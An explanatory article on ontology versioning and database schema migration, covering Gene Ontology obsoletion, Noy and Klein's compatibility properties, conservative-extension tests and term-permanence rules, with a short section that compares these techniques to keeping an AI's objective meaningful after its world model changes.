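# Ontology versioning and schema migration, and what they offer for AI objectives that must survive a change of world model

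## What are ontologies and schemas, and why do they have to change?

A database schema defines a database's tables, their columns, and the constraints that the data must satisfy. In computer science, an ontology is a published, machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Programs, stored records and other people's work come to depend on schemas and ontologies, which then have to change. Ontology versioning and schema migration are the two bodies of practice that deal with the consequences. Their aim goes back to Edgar Codd's 1970 paper *A relational model of data for large shared data banks*, the origin of today's table-based databases, which set the goal that "most application programs should remain unaffected" when the representation of the data changes.

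### A small schema and a small ontology

Suppose a university keeps its staff records in two tables. The table `department` has the columns `id` and `name`; the table `employee` has `id`, `name` and `department_id`. Two constraints apply: no two departments may share an `id`, and every `department_id` must match the `id` of some department. A query is a request for data, written in the terms of the schema. In SQL, the standard query language for such databases, a query for everyone in the botany department looks like this:

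```
SELECT employee.name
FROM employee JOIN department
  ON employee.department_id = department.id
WHERE department.name = 'Botany';
```

The query mentions two tables, four columns and one value, and it works only as long as all seven mean what they meant when somebody wrote it. If an administrator renames the column `department_id`, the database returns an error. If the university renames the department "Plant Sciences", the query still runs but returns an empty list, which is worse because nobody gets a warning. In real systems, such queries are part of application programs. Hartung, Terwilliger and Rahm, in *Recent advances in schema and ontology evolution*, describe programs and schemas as tightly coupled, and point out that several applications may keep using a database in the old way after its owners upgrade it.

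One example of an ontology is the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary that biologists use to describe what genes do. Each entry, called a term, has a name, a written definition, relationships to other terms, and an identifier, a permanent code that stays the same even if the name changes. The identifier for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. The term "hexose biosynthetic process", which means the making of six-carbon sugars, has two parents, "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process", because biosynthesis is a kind of metabolism and a hexose is a kind of monosaccharide, or simple sugar.

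Each of these parent links is an axiom, a formal statement from which a program can draw conclusions. *Ontology change* (Flouris, Manakanatas and colleagues, 2007) defines an ontology as a pair ⟨S, A⟩, where S is the vocabulary and A is the set of axioms that specify how to interpret it. In the sugar example, S contains three terms and A contains two "is a" statements.

An annotation is a record tagged with a term. Each Gene Ontology annotation links the product of a gene, usually a protein, to a term and cites a publication and a code for the type of evidence. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support, drawn from more than 185,000 publications. An annotation to a term implies annotation to all of that term's parents, as Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* explains. A negative annotation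 applies to more specific terms instead, so a protein that lacks protein kinase activity also lacks every more specific kind of it. When an editor moves a term under a new parent, every existing annotation to that term therefore acquires new implications, even though the annotations themselves are unchanged.

### Three causes of change

An ontology is an "explicit specification of a conceptualization", according to a much-cited definition that Gruber gave in the early 1990s and restated in *Ontology* (2009). A conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relationships that people presume to exist in some area of interest. *Ontology versioning on the Semantic Web* (Klein and Fensel, 2001) uses a version of this definition, a specification of a shared conceptualization of a domain, and derives three causes of change from it. The domain can change, the way people conceive of it can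 change, or the way they write that conception down can change. *Ontology Evolution: Not the Same as Schema Evolution* (Noy and Klein, 2004) lists the same three causes.

Their example of a change in the domain is the merger of two university departments. Whether the merger alters the schema or only the data depends on earlier design choices. In the two-table database above, departments are rows, so only the data changes, but an ontology with a separate class for each department needs revision. Either way, the old records pose a problem, because relabelling a 1995 Botany thesis as Biology would attribute it to a department that did not yet exist. *Semantic heterogeneity as a result of domain evolution* (Ventrone and Heiler, 1991) had already described databases in which the meanings of stored values change over time in ways that no simple mapping from old values to new ones can handle.

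Klein and Fensel also give an example from Dutch education. Their small ontology defines "University" as a higher-education institute that offers academic education. A later version adds "HBO", a separate type of institute for professional education, without affecting anything already there. In 2000 the Dutch government allowed both types to call themselves universities, so the definition had to become "professional or academic education". Web pages tagged under the old definition are still correct, because every old university is also a university in the new sense. But a program that has only the new definition can no longer conclude from the tag that an institution teaches academic subjects.

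Klein and Fensel illustrate a change in conceptualization with a bridge in Amsterdam. An ontology of the city's traffic connections, built for cyclists, treats a bridge as a way to cross a canal. If someone adapts the ontology for boats, the bridge becomes a time-consuming obstacle, even though the bridge itself hasn't changed. Flouris and colleagues list further reasons to change an ontology, most of which also belong in this category: someone finds a contradiction or a flaw in the original design, users want the ontology to do something new, or new information becomes available.

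Changes of this kind raise the question of what a term stands for. In *Biomedical Ontologies*, the philosopher Barry Smith objects to a common reading of Gruber's definition, on which ontologies represent concepts and not things. His main example is SNOMED CT, a very large clinical vocabulary. Its topmost entry is "SNOMED CT Concept" and every other entry falls under it, so that, read literally, a patient with a headache is suffering from a SNOMED CT Concept. The distinction matters when a vocabulary is revised. If terms stand for kinds of things in the world, a revision prompted by new knowledge corrects a description, and an old record is still about the same disease. But if terms stand for concepts, the revision may have replaced one concept with another, and the old record may now be about something else.

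The remaining cause, a change in specification, is a kind of translation, for instance from one ontology language into another. Klein and Fensel set it aside because a translation is supposed to preserve meaning. They admit that in practice translations often don't, possibly because the languages differ.

How often such changes happen varies widely. Between November 2022 and July 2025, the Gene Ontology's editors added 768 terms and made 4,173 obsolete, which means that the terms stay on record but annotators should no longer use them. The newly obsolete terms made up about a tenth of the vocabulary, which now has 39,906 terms. Aleksander and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to simplification, the removal of redundancy, and an effort to make the terms for biological processes fit the project's definition of one. These are changes in conceptualization rather than in the cells themselves.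 One batch of obsoletions, for terms about binding to histones (the proteins around which DNA winds), led curators to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. According to *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* (2024), the vocabulary's rate of change remains high and is even increasing, more than twenty years after its first release.

Most database schemas, by contrast, change little. Vassiliadis and Karakasidis (2025), in *Time-Related Patterns Of Schema Evolution*, studied the schema histories of 151 open-source projects, each more than a year long, and found that about two thirds had little or no change after the schema first appeared. The true share is probably higher, since the compilers of the original dataset had already dropped 132 repositories that showed no evolution. The domains of these projects may still have changed, and the owners may have been afraid to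 touch their schemas. Vassiliadis and Karakasidis describe an aversion to change, and Hartung and colleagues warn that where revision is difficult, people make necessary changes too late or never.

### Why ontologies are harder to revise

Noy and Klein's main claim in 2004 was that methods for changing schemas do not transfer directly to ontologies. Four of their reasons matter most here.

People query an ontology as well as the data it describes. A laboratory with a list of genes that are unusually active in a tumour will typically run an enrichment analysis to find which Gene Ontology terms are attached to those genes more often than chance would predict. The result is a list of terms, whereas a query of the staff database returns a list of people and uses the column names only to find them.

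An ontology also carries formal meaning, so a program can use its axioms to infer facts that nobody entered. Suppose that every employee must have a department, and one employee's record lacks it. A database with that constraint rejects the record. A reasoning program using the equivalent axiom in OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, infers that the employee has some department that nobody has recorded. The two treat missing information differently. Databases normally make the closed-world assumption that their data are complete, whereas the Gene Ontology follows an open-world model, in which a missing annotation does not mean that a gene lacks the function. Deleting a constraint therefore lets more data in, while deleting an axiom removes conclusions that someone may rely on.

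Ontologies also reuse one another. The fullest edition of the Gene Ontology links to ten outside ontologies, including one for chemicals and one for cell types, so a change to the chemical ontology can alter what follows from a biological term. Flouris and colleagues observe that once an ontology is published, its makers cannot tell who uses which part or for what purpose, so they cannot predict the effects of a change. Klein and Fensel thought the web would make this worse, because programs would use the data directly, with no human in between who had enough background knowledge to notice an absurd combination.

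Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2004. Uschold (2015) compared ontologies and database schemas on twenty-five features and found differences in 90% of them, but judged the differences "mostly historical, not technical". The gap in formal meaning has closed a little from both sides. Ontology users now have SHACL, a web standard for checking data against constraints much as a database does. SHACL makes the closed-world assumption, and *SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies* (2025) addresses the problem of running its checks on data to which an ontology adds inferred facts. On the database side, companies have begun to write down what their columns mean. Apache Ossie, an open specification still in the Apache Software Foundation's incubator, offers a common format for defining terms such as "revenue", whose definition otherwise tends to differ between dashboards. *Apache Ossie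 (Incubating)*, by the data company Snowflake, describes it as a specification for "both semantic layer and ontology". Because Snowflake backs the project and the project is young, this description is better evidence of what the industry wants than of what it has achieved.

Schemas, like ontologies, are now often reused by people their designers don't know, and this has brought some of the same problems. Uschold credits web addresses, used as global identifiers, with making schemas much easier to share. Schemas now also define the messages that web services exchange, so a company that publishes such an interface has strangers depending on it, just as the editors of an ontology do. Querying the description itself is still mainly something ontology users do, although Ossie's backers want AI agents to read business definitions directly.

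Ontology builders still lack many of the standard tools for making changes that database administrators have. An administrator can add a column with standard SQL statements, which vary somewhat between products. For ontologies there is "no single agreed-upon way to represent or communicate" a change, according to *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*; a biologist typically files a request in plain English and a specialist editor translates it into edits. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) adds that reuse has become harder where one ontology imports another that imports a third, and that editors have no clear guidelines for deciding when to make a term obsolete. *OM4OV* (2024) still calls ontology versioning underexplored, more than two decades after Klein and Fensel wrote about it.

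### The likeness to an AI's objective

An AI agent that plans ahead uses a world model, an internal representation of its environment, to predict what will happen. Its objective is what its designers want it to bring about, expressed formally as a utility function *U* that gives a number to each state in the model's set of states *S*. An objective written this way depends on the world model much as an annotation depends on a vocabulary, or a stored query on a schema. If further learning replaces the model with one whose states form a different set *S′*, *U* assigns no numbers to the new states until something translates between the two sets. Writers on AI safety call this an ontological crisis. Techniques for retiring terms, matching versions and keeping old queries working might therefore help to specify objectives that survive such a revision, but this is a hypothesis, and there are obvious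 reasons to doubt it. An ontology has editors, permanent identifiers and often a public record of changes, while a learned world model may consist of millions of numbers with none of these. Gruber also notes that an agent which communicates through an ontology need not use the ontology's terms to encode its own knowledge, so a well-kept public vocabulary guarantees nothing about the states over which *U* is defined. The most worrying failure may be an objective that still returns a number for every state, but no longer the number its designers intended, much as the botany query kept running after the department changed its name.

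## When is a new version compatible with the old one?

A new version of an ontology is backward compatible if what people built for the old version still works. But stored records, queries and reasoning programs depend on different parts of an ontology, so a version can be compatible for one of them and not for another. Noy and Klein therefore split compatibility into four properties:

- A new version preserves instance data if no record loses information when it moves to that version.
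- It preserves query results if every answer that a query used to return still comes back. Extra answers are allowed.
- It preserves consequences if every fact that followed from the old axioms still follows from the new ones.
- It preserves consistency if it introduces no contradiction.

Even a small change can pass some of these tests and fail another. Suppose a university's staff ontology contains the class "Professor" (a class is a term for a kind of thing), and the editors add "Visiting professor" beneath it. The existing records don't change. The editors have removed no axiom, so every old inference still holds, and the new subclass cannot create a contradiction because it has no other constraints. But a query for the most specific terms, those with nothing beneath them, used to return "Professor" and no longer does. A program that builds its menu of job titles from that query would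 lose the "Professor" option.

A change can pass one test of compatibility and fail another. Klein and Fensel's wider definition of "University" kept the old tags correct but lost the consequence that a tagged institution teaches academic subjects. Declaring "Student" and "Employee" disjoint, meaning that nobody can be both, removes no axiom and so loses no consequence. But if the data records even one postgraduate as both, the ontology and its data contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the broken version still passes the test of whether old consequences are preserved.

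Consistency is the easiest of the four to check automatically, because standard reasoning programs report contradictions. But the check catches only errors that contradict an axiom, and many ontologies have very few axioms that an error could contradict. According to *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026), only 26 of the 11,454 active terms in the 2023 release of the Disease Ontology appear in strong constraints such as disjointness. An editor could therefore file most diseases under a plainly wrong parent without causing a contradiction.

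### What happens to existing records

Noy and Klein also classify individual change operations by their effect on instance data. Some operations preserve all the data, some preserve it if someone translates part of it into a new form, and some may lose data. The staff ontology has an example of each common case.

| Change | Example | Effect on existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Add a class or property | Add "Visiting professor" | Nothing lost |
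| Widen what a property may hold | "Supervisor" may be any employee, where before it had to be a professor | Nothing lost |
| Gather several properties into a new class | Street, town and postcode become an "Address" | Nothing lost after translation |
| Delete a property | Remove "office number" | All its values lost |
| Narrow what a property may hold | "Supervisor" must now be a professor | Other supervisors become invalid |
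| Declare two classes disjoint | Nobody may be both student and employee | Records in both classes become invalid |

These effects do not simply add up when an editor makes several changes. In an ontology of roads, for example, "Motorway" and "Local road" might each have their own "speed limit" property, which an editor decides to attach once, to their shared parent "Road". If the software treats this as separate steps, removing the property from the two classes deletes every road's limit, and attaching a new property to "Road" provides only an empty field. If the software treats the edit as a single operation, "move this property to the parent", every road inherits the property and keeps its number. The starting and finishing ontologies are the same in both cases, so whether the speed limits are kept depends on the record of what the editor meant to do. Database researchers have built languages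 of operators for such edits, and some of the operators have exact inverses.

### Conservative extensions

Noy and Klein's test for consequences detects only lost conclusions. An update that only adds axioms to an OWL ontology always passes, because OWL is based on description logics, a family of formal languages in which new axioms never invalidate old conclusions. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025), in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, contrast this with logic programming, where extending the knowledge base can invalidate earlier inferences. An addition to an OWL ontology can still do damage by producing new conclusions about old terms.

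Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed checking for this with a notion from mathematical logic, the conservative extension. Let *T₁* be the old ontology, *T₂* the axioms that someone wants to add, and Γ a chosen set of terms and relations from the old ontology. Write *C* ⊑ *D* for "every *C* is a *D*", and ⊨ for "entails". Then *T₁* ∪ *T₂* is a conservative extension of *T₁* with respect to Γ if, for all descriptions *C* and *D* built from Γ alone,

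*T₁* ∪ *T₂* ⊨ *C* ⊑ *D* if and only if *T₁* ⊨ *C* ⊑ *D*.

In other words, the enlarged ontology entails nothing about the chosen vocabulary that the old one did not already entail. *C* and *D* can be single terms or compound descriptions, such as "lecture given by a professor".

Ghilardi and colleagues give an example from an ontology of web services, programs that other programs call over the internet. In the old ontology, every service of the type `MyWebService` takes at least one integer and at least one array (an ordered list of values) as input, and nothing is both an integer and an array. The developer then adds three axioms about user IDs:

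```
MyWebService ⊑ ∃input.UserID    every MyWebService has a user ID as an input
UserID ⊑ ¬Array                 no user ID is an array
UserID ⊑ ¬Integer               no user ID is an integer
```

The three axioms all mention the new term `UserID` and seem only to describe it, but together they also restrict `MyWebService`. The old ontology allows a `MyWebService` whose inputs are all integers or arrays. The enlarged one does not, because it requires every `MyWebService` to have a user ID among its inputs, and a user ID can be neither an integer nor an array. It therefore implies that every `MyWebService` has some input that is neither an integer nor an array. That statement uses only old vocabulary, but it did not follow from the old ontology. A program written to handle only integers and arrays will now receive a third type of input. The axioms have this effect only in combination, since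 dropping any one of them makes the extension conservative again.

A witness concept is a description that something could satisfy before the change but nothing can satisfy afterwards. Here it is "a `MyWebService` whose inputs are all integers or arrays". Ghilardi and colleagues want software to show the witness concept to the developer, who then decides whether the new consequence was intended. It may well have been, since perhaps the services do need user IDs. Similarly, when an AI's world model changes through useful learning, it will usually produce new conclusions about familiar things. A failed test therefore means that somebody needs to review the change, but it can't distinguish a discovery from a mistake.

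The result also depends on the choice of Γ. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) describes a university ontology with one part about lectures and another about employment. A designer adds that every introductory lecture in theoretical computer science covers automata theory and complexity theory, and that the two are different subjects. The extension is conservative if Γ contains only the employment terms, as it should be, but not if Γ contains the lecture terms, because each of these introductory lectures now has at least two subjects.

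But "at least two" can be stated only in a language that can express counts. In a description logic without number restrictions, the same addition is conservative for the lecture terms too, so whether the new version is safe depends on which questions its users can express.

Real revisions delete and rewrite axioms as well as adding them, so the new version rarely contains all of the old one. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, survey inseparability, a more general notion that covers this case. Two versions are inseparable for a given vocabulary if they have the same consequences in it. There are several kinds of inseparability, suited to different uses of an ontology. Someone who only browses the hierarchy needs the two versions to agree on which named terms fall under which others. Someone who reasons with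 compound descriptions needs the same agreement for those descriptions too, and someone who queries records through the ontology needs every relevant query to return the same answers on every possible set of data.

### How the test works, and what it costs

A vocabulary yields infinitely many descriptions, so a program can't check them all one at a time. Ghilardi and colleagues' algorithm instead sorts them into finitely many cases, each a pair (*t*, *U*). The profile *t* lists which of the old ontology's descriptions an individual does and doesn't satisfy. *U* is the set of profiles, in terms of the added axioms, that the individual could still have once those axioms apply.

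The algorithm starts with individuals considered without their neighbours. It then builds cases for individuals that are linked to others, using the cases already found to describe those neighbours, and repeats this step. If it reaches a case in which *U* is empty, the old ontology allows an individual that the enlarged one rules out, so the extension is not conservative. If a round produces no new cases, the extension is conservative. In the web-service example, *t* describes a `MyWebService` linked only to integers and arrays. None of those inputs can be a user ID, so *U* is empty.

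The procedure always stops, because there are at most 2^|*T₁*| × 2^(2^|*T₂*|) cases, where |*T*| is the length of an ontology in symbols. But that bound is enormous, and the computation required depends heavily on what the ontology language can express.

| Logic | What it can express | Worst-case time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| EL with acyclic definitions | "and", "some"; no term defined, even indirectly, through itself | Polynomial |
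| EL | "and", "some" | Exponential |
| ALC | also "not", "or", "all" | Doubly exponential |
| ALCQI | also counting and inverse relations | Doubly exponential |
| ALCQIO | also named individuals | Undecidable |

The result for ALC is from Ghilardi and colleagues, the next two are from Lutz and colleagues, and Botoeva and colleagues survey the results for EL. "Doubly exponential" means growth like 2^(2^*n*), where adding one to *n* squares the running time. "Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer in every case. No complete test can exist for OWL DL, the version of OWL designed for automated reasoning, because it includes everything in ALCQIO.

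The figure for ALC is less discouraging when the change is small, because the running time is doubly exponential only in the size of the added axioms. It is singly exponential in the size of the old ontology, and ordinary reasoning in ALC already takes exponential time in the worst case. If the developer wants to protect only part of the old vocabulary, however, the time becomes doubly exponential in the size of the old ontology too. The shortest witness may also be triply exponential in length, which is too long to be useful as an explanation to a human editor.

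A stricter definition requires that every situation the old ontology permits remain possible after the addition, for some choice of what the new terms apply to. This better protects the answers to queries over data, because it doesn't depend on what a particular language can express. However, Lutz and colleagues proved that whether an addition meets this definition is undecidable even for ALC, and Botoeva and colleagues report the same for EL.

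Jung and colleagues discuss another route, the uniform interpolant, which is a set of statements that uses only a chosen vocabulary and captures everything the ontology entails in that vocabulary. An editor could compute the new version's interpolant for the old vocabulary and check whether the old version entails it. But some ontologies have no uniform interpolant for some vocabularies, and in EL an interpolant can be triply exponential in size.

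The top row of the table is the most useful for biomedical ontologies, because many of them, including SNOMED CT, are acyclic EL ontologies or close to it. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter ran such a test on real releases. Their program compared consecutive versions of SNOMED CT from January 2009 to January 2010, each with more than 300,000 terms, in about eleven minutes on a desktop computer. It also compared 71 consecutive versions of the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, after the researchers reduced them to the logic it can handle. Across the experiments, it produced 687,813 examples of differences. These contained about six names on average and 98 at most, so the worst cases did not occur.

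The thesaurus comparisons also show that compatibility depends heavily on the intended use. Between two versions from December 2003, 289 terms had gained consequences that simple queries about individual records could detect. Conjunctive queries, which combine several conditions much as the botany query did, could detect new consequences for 1,747 terms, so checking only the simple queries would have missed most of the affected terms. These old experiments show that logical comparison is feasible for large vocabularies in a weak logic, but not that editors now use it routinely.

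### What OWL's version labels leave unchecked

OWL gives editors a cheaper way to deal with compatibility, which is to declare it. The header of an ontology file can contain statements like these:

```
staff:ontology  a  owl:Ontology ;
    owl:versionIRI              staff:2026-03-01 ;
    owl:priorVersion            staff:2025-09-01 ;
    owl:backwardCompatibleWith  staff:2025-09-01 .
```

`versionIRI` gives a release its own web identifier, and `priorVersion` names an earlier release. Editors use `backwardCompatibleWith` to declare that every identifier from the earlier version keeps its intended meaning, so people can switch to the new version without further checks. They use `incompatibleWith` to warn that the new version is not backward compatible. If the file contains neither statement, users should not assume compatibility.

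Reasoning programs treat all of these as comments and draw no conclusions from them, so an editor could delete half of the axioms, declare the new version backward compatible and get no error. The declaration also covers the whole ontology, so a laboratory that uses forty terms can't tell from it whether any of those terms changed. Nor does it specify which of Noy and Klein's four properties the editors meant.

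A reasoner could verify only the part of such a declaration that concerns axioms. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* points out that changes to a definition written in ordinary language are far harder to assess. If an editor rewrites the text defining "employed" but leaves the axioms alone, the two versions will be identical under every logical test in this section, although annotators who follow the new wording may tag different people.

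### Version numbers and current practice

Software developers often state compatibility in the version number. Semantic versioning uses numbers of the form major.minor.patch. A higher major number marks an incompatible change, a higher minor number compatible additions, and a higher patch number a compatible bug fix.

Ontology editors can easily copy the format, but they still have to decide what counts as incompatible. The three axioms about user IDs remove nothing, which suggests a minor release, but they are not a conservative extension, which suggests a major one. To an editor, deleting a false axiom feels like a patch, but users lose every conclusion that depended on it. A strict rule could require a new major number whenever the ontology's consequences for existing terms change. Almost every scientific correction would then count as a major release, and users would soon learn to ignore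 the warning.

Biomedical ontologies are mostly encouraged to use dates as version labels. The OBO Foundry coordinates a large family of ontologies that includes the Gene Ontology. Its *Principle* on versioning allows dates or numbers but prefers dates, because they fit the dated web addresses that the Foundry requires for releases. It gives the form of a semantic version as "NN.n" but doesn't say when either part should go up. ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals, numbers its releases in sequence (187, for example). Neither a date nor a sequence number shows whether a release is compatible with the one before it.

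The Foundry does require that people always be able to retrieve the exact file they used. Each official release needs its own permanent address, and editors may not alter a released file, even to fix a bug. They must put the fix in a new release. An automated review checks that the address has the right format and leads to a file with a matching version identifier, but it does not compare the file with its predecessor. Researchers can therefore always retrieve the version behind a published result, but these rules do not help them decide whether to adopt a newer one.

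Recent papers suggest that ontology projects are getting better at listing their changes. *Expanding the Human Ancestry Ontology to include under-represented populations and ethnicities* (2026) describes a move to a standard development kit that generates a report of the differences for every release, so the documentation no longer relies on editors' memory. *A Fourfold Pathogen Reference Ontology Suite* (2025) describes plans for ready-made quality checks, a changelog, and a trial version that users can review before each release. The user review may be the most valuable part, since users know which consequences they depend on.

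These projects may be ahead of the field. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies* reports that version documentation is often just a new date for the whole ontology, without any indication of which classes changed. Even a complete list of edits does not show their consequences. For example, a report that showed the three new lines about `UserID` would not show that services limited to integers and arrays had become impossible.

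Semantic versioning is easier to find among schemas than among ontologies. *A layered standards framework for integrating single-cell and spatial omics data* (2026) describes metadata schemas for brain-cell atlases whose developers give each release a semantic version number. Software can also readily enforce compatibility between schema versions. Some messaging systems, for example, reject a new message format that existing programs could not read.

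Ontology users generally have no such gate. *BioPortal*, a 2025 paper on the public repository of that name, describes how the repository's software checks each OBO Foundry ontology daily and uploads it again automatically if it has changed. Anyone who uses the current copy without noting its version can therefore get different inferences from one day to the next, even if their own data and programs have not changed.

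## When does a changed meaning need a new term, and what happens to the old one?

Version labels and compatibility tests apply to whole releases, but a record usually depends on only one or two terms. To protect the record, editors need a rule that an identifier's meaning never changes once assigned. James Cimino called this "concept permanence" in his 1998 paper *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*. Editors may still change a concept's preferred name or flag the concept as inactive.

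Cimino wrote about clinical vocabularies, where a patient's record can outlast many editions of the vocabulary used to code it. Suppose a vocabulary has an entry for "pacemaker", and its editors want to add "percutaneous pacemaker", a device whose wires pass through the skin. In Cimino's view, they can rename the old entry "implantable pacemaker", since that is what it meant all along. This assumes that no doctor had used the old entry for a percutaneous pacemaker. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", because a patient who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may have had something else. Nor can they delete the old entry, even if no doctor will use it again, because the 1980 record still refers to it.

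The rule also affects how editors choose identifiers. Some vocabularies used codes that reflected the hierarchy, with 1280 below 1200 and 1200 below 1000, so moving an entry meant changing its code. Cimino lists this as a bad practice, along with reusing an old code for something new. He also rejects catch-all entries such as "other liver disease, not elsewhere classified". Such an entry covers whatever the rest of the vocabulary leaves out, so its meaning shrinks each time an editor adds a more specific disease. This is semantic drift, a change in what a term refers to while its identifier stays the same, and here it happens without anyone editing the entry.

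SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* (2026) still measures SNOMED CT, which it publishes, against Cimino's list. The OBO Foundry took longer to adopt a formal rule. Its *Newsletter Issue 8* (2025) announced the approval of Principle 19, which its *Stability of Term Meaning* sets out in full. A term's definition, including its axioms as well as its text, must always denote the same things in reality (its "referents"). If an edit would substantially change the referents, editors must leave the old identifier alone and create a new term.

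### Three cases for the rule

The Foundry's example is the term "phosphoprotein", which means a protein in which at least one amino acid carries a phosphate group. If a study finds 2,000 more phosphoproteins, the term stays the same, because its definition hasn't changed and those proteins were already phosphoproteins. A term therefore refers to everything that fits its definition, whether or not anyone has found it yet.

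Rewording a definition is harder to judge. Editors may fix grammar or clarify the text, but the Foundry lets them decide case by case what counts as minor, provided they consider user feedback. Klein and Fensel's wider definition of "University" was clearly not minor, because it added a class of institutions. Under Principle 19, the wider notion would need its own identifier, and old web pages would keep the old tag and everything that followed from it.

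Other edits look harmless until the world changes. Suppose a university's staff ontology defines "employee" as a person with an employment contract, and an editor changes this to a person on the payroll. If both definitions pick out the same people on the day of the edit, comparing the two lists will show no difference. But if the university later gives employment contracts to staff whose wages are paid by an agency, those staff will fit only the old definition, and tags from before and after the edit will mean different things.

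The Foundry calls for retiring a term if research shows that it never had any referents, because the supposed disease or substance doesn't exist. More generally, it calls for retirement when the old definition "misses the target(s)" its developers intended, or is too vague, too restrictive or too widely misunderstood to save. So if editors meant one thing and described another, they can't simply correct the description, since annotators may have followed it as written.

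Editors also need to know when the science has changed enough to justify an edit. The OBO Foundry's *Maintenance* principle, whose wording is not final, tentatively suggests waiting until several independent laboratories have reached the same conclusion over a year and fewer than 10% of opinions published in that time dissent. If the matter remains controversial, editors can leave the term out, or choose one view and note the controversy.

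### What makes it the same term?

These cases are hard partly because people disagree about whether a term's identity comes from its definition, the things it refers to, or a fixed example. Anyone who writes an AI's objective using categories of things has to make the same choice.

*Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* ties a term's meaning closely to its intension, the properties shared by everything the term applies to. The term's extension is the set of those things. Logicians can represent an intension as a function *f* that maps each possible world *w* to the term's extension *f*(*w*) in that world. The two definitions of "employee" have the same extension in the actual world but different extensions in a world with agency-paid staff, so their intensions differ. Someone who identifies terms by intension would therefore object to the edit at once.

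The drawback is that people often improve a definition without wanting a new term. Someone may know that birches and aspens are different kinds of tree but be unable to tell them apart. Learning the difference improves that person's idea of a birch without changing which trees are birches. If every such improvement produced a new identifier, records about the same trees would end up under many terms. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies* therefore proposes that editors separate the characteristics that define a term's identity from those they may revise. That would make many decisions easier, but somebody has to choose the essential characteristics before knowing what later research will overturn.

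Under Principle 19, whether a term needs replacing depends instead on what it refers to. Editors can improve the description of a disease and keep its identifier, as long as it still refers to the same disease. But they have to know what the old term referred to, which is often least clear when the science is changing.

Biologists can put off deciding whether a changed understanding of a species needs a new name, as Sterner, Witteveen and Franz describe in *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies*. A taxonomist who names a species designates a type specimen, usually a preserved individual, and from then on the name belongs to whichever species includes that specimen. Two taxonomists can disagree about the species' boundaries and still know they mean the same one. In 1898 the botanist Cook praised the method for providing "a designation ready for the final entity" while scientists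 were still working out what that entity was.

A specimen fixes only one member of the species, though, and the species' boundaries still move. Sterner and colleagues cite an analysis of 151 classifications of birds from between 1886 and 2014. It found 19,260 combinations of a name and a meaning, only 11 of which all the authorities used consistently. Between two reviews of the primates that one author published twelve years apart, a third of the names changed in form, meaning or both. A search for a species name can therefore return records that follow different boundaries, so Sterner and colleagues think it important for authors to state which account of the species they are using. An ontology user could similarly record the version along with the term.

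### Why did the term change?

Barry Smith criticised Cimino's approach in *From concepts to clinical reality* (2006) because it bases vocabularies on concepts. He and other realists want terms to stand for universals, which are kinds, such as liver or tumour, that many particular things belong to. A reply, *In defense of the Desiderata*, argued that vocabularies need both concepts and universals.

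The realists' most useful contribution to versioning is an account of why terms change. Ceusters and Smith (2006), in *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies*, complained that existing tools recorded which entries had appeared, disappeared, merged or split, but not the reasons. They separated four kinds of reason, which have different consequences for old records:

| What changed | Example | Consequence for an old record |
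|---|---|---|
| The world | Two university departments merge | It was true at the time and needs no correction |
| Scientific understanding | Virologists identify hepatitis C | Somebody may have to reinterpret it |
| Relevance to the ontology's purpose | Editors decide that branded medicines are out of scope | It is still correct, but its term has gone |
| An editor's mistake | Two spellings produced two entries for one thing | It can move to the surviving entry |

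Ceusters and Smith turned this into a way of scoring revisions. They considered whether a thing exists, whether it is relevant, what the editors believe about both, and whether the entry refers to what the editors intended. These factors combine into fifteen possible situations, only three of them free of error. Leaving out a relevant thing that exists counts as one error, while including a term for something that doesn't exist counts as three, or more if the editors also encoded it wrongly.

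Nobody can be sure which of the fifteen situations is the true one, so editors score past versions by their current beliefs. Suppose that a term in version 1 refers to nothing because of an encoding slip. The editors fix the slip in version 2 and count one error removed. In version 3 they conclude that the thing never existed, and delete the term. They must then rescore version 1 as having had four errors and version 2 as having had three. The fix in version 2 therefore removed only one of the four errors, and the deletion removed the other three. An ontology can also get worse without an edit, if something it describes stops existing and the editors don't notice.

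Critics doubted that any of this required a belief in universals. As Sterner and colleagues recount, Gary Merrill argued in 2010 that Smith and Ceusters had given editors no practical way to tell whether a term stood for a universal. Smith and Ceusters replied in *Ontological realism* that they were offering a method, not a metaphysical doctrine, and that even someone who denied that universals exist could treat talk of them as shorthand for scientists' beliefs. They also conceded that there is no simple way to decide which terms refer to universals.

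That concession makes the philosophical dispute less important for everyday editing. An editor who thinks that terms stand for concepts can still record that an experiment refuted one of them. But few vocabularies recorded such reasons. *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* assessed SNOMED CT's change history and found that it only partially separated changes in reality from changes in understanding.

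### How editors retire a term

Editors who retire a term keep its identifier and remove most of what a program could infer from it. An abridged Gene Ontology entry shows the result:

```
id: GO:0000170
name: obsolete sphingosine hydroxylase activity
def: "OBSOLETE. Catalysis of the hydroxylation of ..."
comment: ... equivalent to sphingolipid C4-monooxygenase activity.
is_obsolete: true
replaced_by: GO:0102772
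```

The OBO Foundry's procedure has several steps, only some of them compulsory:

1. Editors must mark the term with a flag that software can read. It is `is_obsolete: true` in the format above and `owl:deprecated` in OWL. They must also put the word "obsolete" at the start of the name.
2. They must remove the term's axioms, so that reasoning programs draw no more conclusions from it.
3. They must repair every other axiom that mentions the term. If a valve is part of a chamber and the chamber is part of a pump, retiring "chamber" without a replacement means stating directly that the valve is part of the pump.
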